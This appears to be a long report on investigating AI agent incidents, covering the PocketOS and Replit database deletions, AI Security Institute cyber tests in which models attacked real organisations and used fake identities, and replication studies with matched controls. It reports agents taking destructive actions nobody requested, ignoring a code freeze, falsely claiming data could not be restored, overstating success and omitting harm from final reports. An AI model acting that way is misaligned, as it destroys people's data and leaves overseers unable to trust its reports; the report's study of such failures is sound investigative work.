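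The company still believes the earlier finding that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner's tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The two findings are compatible because the misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, while the misaligned behaviour (conduct at odds with what the developer wants) explains what they did there.

The differences between the models support this reading. All of them had internet access by mistake, but an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, while Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differed and the research model usually continued attacking when Anthropic reran it. The prompts also contributed, since none of them stated which systems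 were in scope.

Anthropic lists weaknesses in each of its methods. The tools for reading a model's internal activity can produce false explanations. Language models did much of the grading, and staff could not check all of it. Investigators can question a model partway through a transcript, which they cannot do with an engineer, but the answers depended on the wording. In one comparison, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% when the question included an assurance that the answer was private. Anthropic also found no single root cause in training for the biased reasoning.

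A developer's stake in the findings is easiest to see when it offers reassurances. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and reports that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. Both claims may well be correct, but outsiders cannot confirm them from the one transcript Anthropic published. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident dates and to staff who may share confidential information.

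### Choosing an investigator and setting the terms

In a separate case, an operator and a developer each reported on the same events. The operator, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran security tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations. The Institute had turned off the developers' safeguards and deliberately switched on internet access, and it accepted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). An operator is well placed to make such a finding because it knows how it set up the system.

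The Institute counted 10 runs with such actions out of 122 (about 8%), across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine out of 43 (about 21%) for Mythos 5 alone. A reader who saw only one of these figures would get a different impression of the model's behaviour depending on which one it was. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. The shared finding deserves more trust than either report alone, since each organisation had its own work to defend, the Institute its test design and Anthropic its model.

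Outside investigators differ in how independent they are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have expertise and hold no equity in the company they assess, and announces that a METR team is getting access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with no financial stake may still not be free to publish. When METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under an earlier agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage. It did neither, and readers know this because the reviewers disclosed the terms. An outside investigator should agree in advance on who sets the questions, who selects the records and who can cut the text, and then publish those terms.

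Most companies will never have METR investigators on site. For an incident like the shop's, the operator will have to run the review, preferably under someone who neither set up the credential nor chose the agent. That person should ask the vendor for its records before they expire, and treat the vendor's opinion on the cause as evidence from an interested party. Hiring an outside investigator makes more sense when the losses are large, or when the operator also sells the agent, because then there is no separate vendor to challenge its account.

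## Rebuilding the sequence of events

Once the investigator has the records, the next job is to put the events in order. The harm is usually the best place to start, because it is the part that people dispute least. From there, the investigator works backwards:

1. Fix the harm and its time: what disappeared or stopped working, when that began and ended, and who noticed.
2. Find the action that directly produced it, often a single tool call, and the credential behind that call.
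3. Trace how the agent got that credential, and follow its earlier calls back to the original task.
4. Mark each decision on the way, whether a person or the agent made it, and note what they knew at that moment.
5. Separate what set the incident off, what spread it and what hid it.

The fourth step protects against hindsight. At 09:12, the agent in the invented shop example had only the database's name, "orders-old", and the results of any queries it had run. Anyone who knows the outcome will think the agent should have recognised that the database was live.

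### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls the three parts in the last step the trigger, the amplifier and the concealer. Wu runs a personal assistant, built on language models, that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which this system failed while every automated check showed it as healthy.

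Wu's protocol has five steps, all of which come before any repair. The reviewer draws the full chain from the first event to what the user saw, names the trigger, amplifier and concealer, and rebuilds the timeline, to the minute if the logs allow. The reviewer then asks why the failure happened when it did, looking for conditions that were harmless separately but had just coincided for the first time. Finally, the lesson goes into the system's automatic checks.

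In one incident, a malformed character in scraped text cut a request short, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote that error into the channel that carried the job's data, so the job stored it as a finding. A language model then read a store full of error messages and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the user received as a routine digest. The malformed character triggered the fault, and the shared channel amplified it. The fault stayed hidden mainly because the digest looked like any other.

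The most important repair was a one-symbol change that sent log messages to a separate channel. Deleting the bad character would have fixed that night's digest, but the next error could have caused the same problem. Wu calls repairs that fix only the trigger "cosmetic" and traces every recurrence in the collection to one of them.

The agent's decisive step may not look like an error. In another of Wu's incidents, an agent finished a task and saved its notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the surrounding software reserved for a control file. If that file contained any text, the model was instructed to reply with only an acknowledgement, which another component then removed from outgoing messages. The user got no replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed. An investigator who searched the log only for failed commands would have missed the cause.

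The failures in the collection went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of them. Wu therefore says incident reports of the kind Ezell and colleagues proposed should record how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it.

The 60-day case, in which a backup kept failing, also shows how a timeline can go wrong. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, which was recorded in the diagnosis as normal. Six explanations failed before the operating system's audit log revealed the block. An empty search result belongs in a timeline only if the investigator knows that the search tool had permission to read the data.

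Wu's evidence comes from one system. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also co-wrote the postmortems and drafted the paper. Nearly every incident divided neatly into trigger, amplifier and concealer, but the protocol required reviewers to name all three, so this is weak evidence for the scheme. The scheme is still useful as a set of questions, because reviewers who ask only what triggered an incident will tend to stop at the agent's last command.

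### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026. Most of what the public knows comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post that the company's founder, Crane, published on X the next day.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS had restored its data from a three-month-old backup, so every booking and sign-up since then was missing. The loss was caused by a single request to Railway, which hosted the database, to delete a storage volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

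The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. According to Crane, it decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume. The deletion request used an access token that the agent had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane says he had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete data.

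Even the length of the disruption is uncertain. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports a "30-hour outage", but Crane's "30+ hours" was the time that had passed when he was writing. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, though the recent data was still missing. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that he announced the recovery on Sunday, so the recent data was missing for about two days. Crane does not say how long his customers had no service at all.

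Railway's 30-minute recovery time is measured from when its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane. It is less clear when Cooper first knew about the deletion. Crane writes that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of it and quotes a reply, but later in the same post he complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. The time stamps on the X posts would probably settle this.

Railway gave its own account on the company blog, where Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, printed the same deletion command as Crane. Set against Crane's version, latest event first, it confirms some steps and leaves others out:

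| Crane's account | Railway's account | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The missing data came back | Agrees | Not in dispute |
| The backups went with the volume | They only looked unavailable; off-site copies survived | Railway's storage records |
| One request deleted the production volume at once | Agrees | Railway's request log |
| The agent sent the request | Agrees | The agent's activity log |
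| The token gave access to everything | Agrees | The token's settings |
| The token was in an unrelated file | Mentions only that it was on the user's computer | The agent's record of files it read |
| Crane had made the token to manage domains | Not mentioned | Railway's log of the token's earlier use |
| The agent had met a credential mismatch in staging | Not mentioned | The agent's activity log |
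| Nobody had asked for a deletion | Agrees | The prompts |
| The deletion took nine seconds | Not mentioned | Time stamps on the agent's calls |

Crane is therefore the only source for several important steps, the safety rules he says he had set for the agent, and the age of the backup he restored. He has no obvious reason to invent the mismatch or the unrelated file, but both details make the agent look more reckless and PocketOS less careless.

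Railway's agreement that an agent sent the request is also weaker evidence than it looks. Its server received a valid token, and Abdelwahab notes that the system treated the request exactly as it would have treated one from an ordinary script. Railway does not explain how it knew an agent had sent the request, and may have relied on Crane's account.

In Wu's scheme, the trigger was the credential mismatch and the agent's response to it. There were at least three amplifiers: a token with access to the whole account, a deletion command with no delay or confirmation, and backups that were deleted along with the volume. The deletion was soon discovered, but the extent of the token's access had been hidden beforehand, and the surviving copies were hidden afterwards because Railway's interface showed them as unavailable.

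The token and the instant deletion were both there before that Friday. A plausible answer to Wu's question about why it happened now is that they were probably harmless until an agent that could read the token decided to delete something.

### What each side said about fault

Crane called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design. He argued that the guardrails Cursor advertised against destructive actions did not work, even though he was paying for a leading model and had written explicit safety rules. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because they affected every customer with production data there. He put off the question of how far Anthropic's model was responsible. He hardly discussed his own decision to keep a token where the agent could read it, except to say that he would never have stored it if he had known what the token could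 do.

Railway gave two different accounts. In a statement to Leib, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and called an old endpoint (an address that accepts commands) that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. That account puts most of the blame on the customer and the agent. Abdelwahab conceded more. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface was immediate. The right kind of token existed, he wrote, but the setup process did not make clear which one to choose. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and promised to review how customers create tokens.

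The two sides contradict each other about tokens, and each is partly right. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a single project, or one environment within it, so Crane was wrong about environments. But apart from permissions for outside apps, nothing on the list limits a token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token limited to one environment might have been able to delete the live volume.

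Cursor's and Anthropic's views are missing. Leib asked both for comment and reported no answer, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from either. Cursor's silence matters more for the timeline because most of the records that could be used to check Crane's account are the agent's.

Many people online blamed Crane. Baba Aissa (2026) took the headline *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") from that reaction. Readers of Tom's Hardware asked why the agent had permission to delete volumes and why anyone would use it on a live system. Opinion was more mixed on Railway's forum, where a customer, sungkhum, asked what the company would fix (*Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). The replies criticised both the key left "in a random file" and the broad permissions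 of Railway's tokens.

Some of the criticism depends on a different version of events. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* states that the failure began when PocketOS let Cursor work with production-level access. In Crane's account, the agent was working in staging and found that access on its own. The two versions are closer than they sound, because an agent that can read a file can use any token in it. They differ on whether someone chose to give the agent production access, as TechSpot has it, or left a token on a computer without thinking about the agent, as Crane does.

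Press reports also added errors. Leib described Cursor as Railway's product, which would make one company responsible for both the agent and the host. Leib also called Sunday the day after the incident, while Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page both date the deletion to Friday 24 April. An investigator who builds a timeline from news coverage should trace each entry to whoever first made the claim, because the articles that mention nine seconds, however many there are, count as one source.

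### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent answered that it had guessed instead of verifying, run a destructive action nobody requested, and "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this answer as "the agent on the record, in writing", and much of the press called it a confession.

The agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. When someone asks a model to explain itself, the model generates new text from what is in its context, which here probably included its earlier commands, its rules and an angry customer's question. It has no stored record of its motives, and it could have written an equally fluent answer if something else had caused the deletion. A reasoning trace can mislead too, but at least the model writes it before it acts. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company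 Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributed the grovelling tone to the obsequiousness also seen in consumer chatbots.

The wording of the question matters as well, as it did when Anthropic questioned Mythos 5, and Crane's post does not include it.

The PocketOS agent also seems to have confessed to too much. The longest rule it quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them, but the agent had deleted a storage volume through a web request, which the rule does not mention. Replit's agent, by contrast, had a standing rule against the kind of change it made. The PocketOS agent argued that deleting a volume is far worse than the commands the rule names, which is a fair reading of the rule's purpose. But an investigator should read the instructions themselves to determine whether they covered the action.

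A log could confirm several of the agent's other statements. The prompts would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion. A complete list of tool calls would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or checked which environments used the volume. Anything the agent wrote about the credential mismatch before the deletion would support its stated reason.

The hardest statement to check is that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. If that is false, the agent may have known it was deleting production data, which would be much worse than mistaking its target. Text from before the deletion could make one reading more likely but could not prove it.

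The agent's confession may well be accurate. Wu describes an assistant that answered a question by telling its user to change an unrelated security setting. Weeks later, that setting turned out to matter for a different fault. Wu still counts the advice as a fabrication because the assistant had no grounds for it at the time. Similarly, an agent's account of itself can be right without being evidence, and it is mainly useful for suggesting what to look for in the log.

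Later agents have given shorter explanations. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent's explanation was "Sorry, typo". This explanation is at least easy to test, because the logged command would show whether the agent had misspelled a path or picked the wrong folder.

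Agents can also overstate their success. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, describes an agent that reported a fix as done when it had never reached the code. Jarmak proposes a rule that would cover both kinds of mistake, under which an agent's report can mark work as ready for checking, but only evidence from outside the agent can mark it as complete.

### How well AI finds causes

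The researchers who studied the OpenAI agents relied on a model to read most of the transcripts. Several studies have measured how often a model finds the right cause from such transcripts.

Who&When, an early benchmark published by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, tested whether models could use logs from failed multi-agent tasks to identify the agent responsible and the step where things went wrong. Rebuilding a timeline requires knowing the step, but the best accuracy for that was only 14.2%, compared with 53.5% for the agent.

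Newer models still have this problem. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that models settle on a plausible cause early and leave much of the log unread. The researchers collected 50 failed agent runs with long logs (a median of 286,000 tokens, or word fragments) and had people label the first error that mattered in each. A model then diagnosed each run. In three further rounds, the researchers told it to challenge its own answer and look for evidence it had not examined.

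With this prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.471 to 0.608 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. With a control prompt that only asked the model to reconsider, it reached 0.479. This difference supports the idea that the gain comes from reading more of the log. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does not support it, because that model rose from 0.356 to 0.569 under both prompts.

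Taking a vote did not help either. On a second set of logs, with a median of 100,000 tokens, Raj and colleagues had Opus 4.8 diagnose each failure four times independently and took the majority answer. Voting lowered its score from 0.482 to 0.430, while continued searching raised it to 0.543 at about half the cost. Agreement between several runs of a model is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct, since the runs may all have stopped at the same plausible event.

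Scores fell as logs grew, and additional rounds of searching brought no gain for the longest third of the 50 runs. On short logs, where the model had already read nearly everything, more prompting tended to make it abandon correct answers. GPT-5.5's score on Who&When dropped from 0.516 to 0.437. Finding the exact place also remained hard, with a best score of 0.242 on a set of research tasks where the model had to mark the earliest harmful passage.

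The task in these benchmarks is also simpler than in a real incident, because each failure has one labelled answer. The PocketOS incident involved a mismatch, an overly powerful token and an instant deletion, but only one of them could be the labelled answer in a benchmark.

Pinto used Claude Code over ten days to diagnose eight database incidents in a company's live system, which sent marketing messages by WhatsApp, text and email. Five of the incidents depended on many processes running at once, and in all five the agent first proposed a wrong cause. It eventually found the right one each time, but it usually tested a guess by changing the live system and waiting to see whether the problem went away.

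The slowest case concerned low throughput. The agent blamed the checks before each message, then the scheduler, the batch size, the eligibility of the messages, a volume limit and a waiting period. Measurements ruled out all six. The cause was a setting that let the system retry only five groups of messages at a time, and raising it to eight solved the problem. The setting had been in files the agent could read, but the agent could not see the live figures that would have shown the system hitting the limit.

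In all five of these incidents, the agent lacked access to something it needed. In one case, the application's log cut off the message showing which processes were blocking each other, but the database server's log contained the full message. In four of the five, the agent also reasoned badly, for example by fixating on a problem from weeks earlier.

Pinto classed none of these wrong diagnoses as hallucinations, because each fitted the evidence the agent had seen. In the Undo survey, some of the engineering leaders who blamed hallucinations for wrong diagnoses may have been using the word for any confident mistake.

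The study cannot show that better access would have prevented the errors. Pinto directed the agent and was also the only person who classified its mistakes. The open-weight model DeepSeek served about 79% of the calls and Claude Opus about 17%. He did not track which model produced which guess, so a stronger model might have made fewer errors. People on the team also caught the false starts, because they knew enough about databases to doubt a diagnosis and ask for the right evidence.

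Pinto's easiest suggestion to follow is to keep a written list of rejected causes, with the evidence against each, so that a new session does not return to them. Wu's rule, drawn from the 60-day backup failure, is to collect a new kind of evidence when an explanation fails, before changing any code. An investigator who uses an agent would therefore treat its first diagnosis as a candidate for the list and ask what the log would contain if that diagnosis were wrong.

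## Testing by replication whether the named cause produces the harm

An explanation can fit everything in the log and still be wrong. One way to test it is to rebuild the situation with and without the suspected cause and see whether removing the cause stops the harm. Wang and colleagues did this for 96 publicly reported agent incidents, using a framework they call ROGUE-AI. They had no access to the companies' logs, so they treated each report as a causal claim that agents do this kind of damage more often when the blamed condition is present than when it is absent.

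### The Replit deletion

Their main example is the database that Replit's coding agent deleted while working for SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app by describing to the agent what he wanted, and he posted about the experience as he went. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the deletion to 18 July 2025. According to SaaStr, the agent removed 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

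SaaStr lists five problems and says the biggest was that the agent had direct access to the live database during development. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and explains that nobody there had imagined the app used a single database for everything. The agent also ignored a code freeze, despite what SaaStr counts as eleven warnings in capital letters. Afterwards it told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that he tried anyway and succeeded. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered databases.

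Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Masad said this change would prevent such deletions "categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. Changes it makes to the structure of the development database can reach the production database only when the customer publishes the app and approves them.

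The customer and the vendor both pointed to the shared database, and the vendor's repair removed it but kept the agent. Neither party had tested whether the database caused the harm.

### Building the two copies

Wang and colleagues break each report into a task, an environment, a hazard (the part of the environment that the report blames), an action and a harm. They then build two offline versions. One contains the hazard. The other is a matched control, a copy of the experiment that differs only in lacking the suspected cause. For Replit, the two versions look like this:

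| Part of the claim | Incident version | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix a broken search in a demo app | Same |
| Environment | Code repository under a freeze | Same |
| Hazard | Tests recreate a table in the live database | Tests use a temporary database |
| Action | Run the tests to check the fix | Same |
| Harm | 1,206 live records disappear | Live records stay intact |

The control keeps whatever makes the action attractive, so an agent has the same reason to run the tests in either version, but the tests destroy live data only in the incident version. Ordinary code inspects the database at the end of each session because agents' own reports are unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of the 136 sessions where it caused harm.

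For a given model, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two harm rates:

effect = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

The experimenters decide which sessions contain the hazard. This matters because a simple comparison of real companies would mix the hazard's effect with the effects of other differences. Companies that share one database between development and production may also give vaguer instructions or keep worse backups.

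A replication has to meet five conditions:

1. The harm can happen when the hazard is present. A script that behaves recklessly must be able to cause it.
2. The harm cannot happen without the hazard. The same recklessness must do no damage in the control.
3. The two versions differ in nothing else. Code compares their files, tools and prompts.
4. An ordinary way of doing the task leads to the hazard, with no stronger push than the report describes.
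5. Every element comes from the report or a primary source. Builders fill gaps with neutral defaults and may not add a rule, a hint or pressure.

If the harm cannot occur without the hazard and the versions differ only in the hazard, the comparison is fair, but only for the rebuilt situation. Whether the result also applies to the original incident depends on how natural the path to the hazard is and how closely the rebuild follows the report.

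### What the Replit replication found

Wang and colleagues report that the models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of 15 control sessions. They do not give an exact count for the incident sessions, but if it were 8 of 15, the estimated effect would be 8/15 − 0/15, or 53 percentage points.

They use Fisher's exact test to check whether chance could explain such a gap. Suppose the hazard made no difference, and 8 of the 30 sessions were going to end in harm anyway. The probability that all eight would fall among the 15 incident sessions is the number of ways to choose 8 sessions from those 15, divided by the number of ways to choose 8 from all 30:

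C(15,8) / C(30,8) = 6,435 / 5,852,925 ≈ 0.001

The test is one-sided: it checks only whether there is more harm with the hazard than without it. Chance would produce this result about once in 900 tries. With a hundred or so replications, a few could pass by luck, so Wang and colleagues apply a standard correction (Benjamini–Hochberg) that makes the threshold stricter. They call a replication "supported" if its corrected p-value is below 0.05.

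The average was about half, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records, in 6 main sessions or in 60 repeats. In the same test software, GPT-5.6-sol caused no harm in three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of three. Most of the deletions therefore presumably came from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wang and colleagues also ran two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, three times each. Neither product deleted anything, because their models stopped to ask for permission under the code freeze.

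Ignoring the freeze therefore also seems to have contributed. The experiment cannot measure how much, because the freeze was in force in both versions.

The replication also differs from the real incident. In the replication, the agent destroys the records by running tests. In the agent's own account, as reported by Analytics India Magazine, it saw an empty database, "panicked", and ran a "push" that it assumed was safe. Deletion through tests is still plausible, because The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. But according to The Stack, Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack also reports that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, neither of which was among the five models that Wang and colleagues tested. Their result is good evidence that a shared database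 lets routine development work destroy live data, but much weaker evidence about what this agent did on 18 July.

### Results across the catalogue

Wang and colleagues started with 253 reported incidents and kept 199 in which, as far as they could verify, an action the agent chose had caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of these, 63 first appeared in public reports in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Almost all the growth was in incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while those with one rose from 50 to 59. Because these are counts of public reports, they partly reflect how many agents companies were using and how interested the press was, and they cannot show that any single agent had become more likely to fail.

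Of the 199 incidents, 72 did damage in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker. Only two involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. By contrast, 88 of the 89 researchers' demonstrations in the catalogue involved an attacker. Hasan and Biswas (2026) similarly found in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* that the most consequential of 547 failures that users had reported on GitHub arose during ordinary tasks.

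The 108 replications cover 96 incidents, because the team rebuilt some incidents more than once. Each of the five models ran three times in every version. The models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, at the low end, repeated it in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions.

The headline figure, that 89% of the replications reproduced the harm, needs more care. In the main runs, the outcomes were:

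| Outcome with the five models | Replications |
|---|---|
| Supported | 32 |
| Some harm, but too little to count as supported | 23 |
| Harm, but no control to compare with | 2 |
| No harm | 51 |

The five models reproduced 57 of the 108 reports, or 53%, counting a report as reproduced if at least one session caused the harm. The team then reproduced 39 of the 51 failures, bringing the total to 96, or 89%. In 23 of those 39 cases, older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, caused the harm in an unchanged replication. The other 16 needed changes first, such as more turns for the agent or a product detail missing from the original report. The 89% is a fair measure of how many reports describe something that some model will do, but 32 of 108 is the better measure of whether the blamed cause produces the harm in recent models.

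Even some of the 32 have problems. Five have no control that differs from the incident version only in the hazard. In two others, a malicious mail server copies every message, so any email the agent sends counts as harm, whatever the model decides.

A control is valid only if even a reckless agent would cause no harm in it, so a near-zero rate of harm in the controls mainly confirms that they were built correctly. The new information from the replication is how often an ordinary agent causes harm when the hazard is present. Other necessary conditions, such as the Replit agent's permission to write to the database, would pass the same test, so a replication that supports the hazard as a cause does not show that it was more important than those conditions.

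A matched control can isolate a cause as small as one line of configuration. For the Hugging Face incident, Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, in which agents with impossible tasks began to use a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which could not finish because their decryption key had gone to another agent. When a line in the configuration listed the board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

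### What warnings reveal about the cause

To learn why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the replications that each model had repeated most. Without any change, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions.

Adding a note after each tool output to state the danger and its consequence lowered the rate of harm for all five models. In the Replit replication, the agent read that running the tests would destroy the live data. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other four models each did so in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, harm occurred in 83% to 98% of sessions, so the extra text alone did not cause the reduction. The rate was 58% to 82% when the note gave the fact without the consequence, and 67% to 80% when the rule was repeated in the user's message. For the two GPT models,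 removing pressure from the task lowered harm the most, to 16% for GPT-5.6-sol.

In a separate experiment, *SEAM* (2026) found a similar result for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It paired each hazardous task with a harmless version as a control. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction cut harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22% for the general-purpose models. The sentence had little effect on two models built specifically for computer use, which still acted harmfully 71.6% and 50.7% of the time.

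If a warning stops the harm, the agent probably lacked information or failed to see what it implied, and a company can fix that in the environment. If the agent goes ahead despite the warning, the fault more likely lies in the model itself. Wang and colleagues looked for both patterns by cutting off 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and letting the same model choose again, with one edit at a time. In 118 sessions, at least one edit reduced the harm by half or more. In most of these, either the task had asked for the step or the agent had never seen the hazard. But in 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49, no edit helped, not even a warning immediately before the step. GPT-5.6-luna had no such sessions among its 34.

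Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and the task. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. The 2% figure covers only five models of roughly the same generation. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they tested later on 63 of the replications, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, against 15% to 35% for the other five on the same set. It did not make five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had repeated.

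### What a failed replication leaves open

Even if no session ends in harm, the true rate may be well above zero. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 20% after 15 sessions without harm and about 11% after 30. An agent that deletes a database in one session in ten would be too dangerous for production, yet it could easily pass a test of 15 sessions.

In a replication of a reported incident in which Amazon's Kiro tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 sessions. This doesn't rule out Kiro as the cause, because the replication used a different model, and even that model could still cause harm in up to 11% of sessions. Wang and colleagues note that reports of such deletions give the harmful command but little of what came before it, so the builders of the replication had to guess the earlier conversation and tool outputs.

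Those guesses can change the answer. As a check, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were almost the same, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old. But the two versions disagreed in 5 of the 11 cases about whether the incident had repeated. Some of this disagreement is luck, since each incident had only three sessions. Even so, the result for a single incident, which is what a dispute is usually about, is less trustworthy than the totals across many.

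A company with its own logs and the original model can do better by restarting the model from a point inside the incident, but the rerun may not start from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored several copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

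None of these divergences changed the final result of the task, and the experiment used a fixed script in place of a model, so their importance for real incidents is unknown. Agreement between reruns does not show that they are faithful to the original run. An investigator should do at least one rerun with nothing changed and compare it with what actually happened.

### Replacing the agent with a person

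Wang and colleagues always remove the hazard and keep the agent. Their study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether an engineer or an ordinary script would have deleted the same records. A company needs that comparison if it argues, as Amazon did about Kiro, that any developer tool could have caused the same outage.

Some replay methods come closer to testing the named cause by changing what the agent did. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) takes a recorded run, lets the model choose one step again, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Shah validated the method only on synthetic examples with known answers. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) runs new agent code against part of a recorded failure, which tests a repair but includes no matched control. Jarmak would ask whether replacing the suspect action with a correct one, with everything before it unchanged,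 would have prevented the failure. This comparison is demanding because engineers do not always take the correct action either.

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose replaying the incident with one agent suppressed and measuring how far the probability of harm falls. No experiment has tested this design yet. The replay would show what happens if nobody does the agent's job, but in most companies somebody else would have done it. The measure also fails when several agents could each have caused the harm. If another agent would cause the harm instead, suppressing any single one changes nothing, and each looks innocent. To address this, Sardianos and colleagues add a comparison in which the investigator suppresses all the agents at once.

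The experiment that would settle the argument keeps the hazard and changes who does the work. For the invented shop, it would mean building a copy of the system with the broad credential and the misleadingly named "orders-old" database. The investigator would give the request to delete old test databases to the agent, to engineers who normally do such work, and to whatever script the shop would otherwise have used. Nobody would hear about the hazard in advance. The agent's own contribution is then

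Pr(harm | agent, hazard present) − Pr(harm | person, hazard present)

with a similar difference for the script. A result near zero would support the vendor, and a large positive one would support the engineer.

Small trials would often be inconclusive. If the agent deleted the live orders in 8 of 15 sessions and the engineers did so in 2 of 15, the same one-sided Fisher test would give a p-value of about 0.025. If the engineers did so in 4 of 15, the p-value would be about 0.13, and the evidence would be too weak to rule out chance. More agent sessions cost very little (Wang and colleagues spent $3.28 on each replication, including the runs of all five models), but engineers' time is expensive. People who know they are in a study may also take more care than they would during normal work, and outsiders may lack the local knowledge that would make a colleague stop at "orders-old". Even if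 the agent and the engineers cause harm at the same rate per task, an agent that does fifty times as many tasks will cause more incidents.

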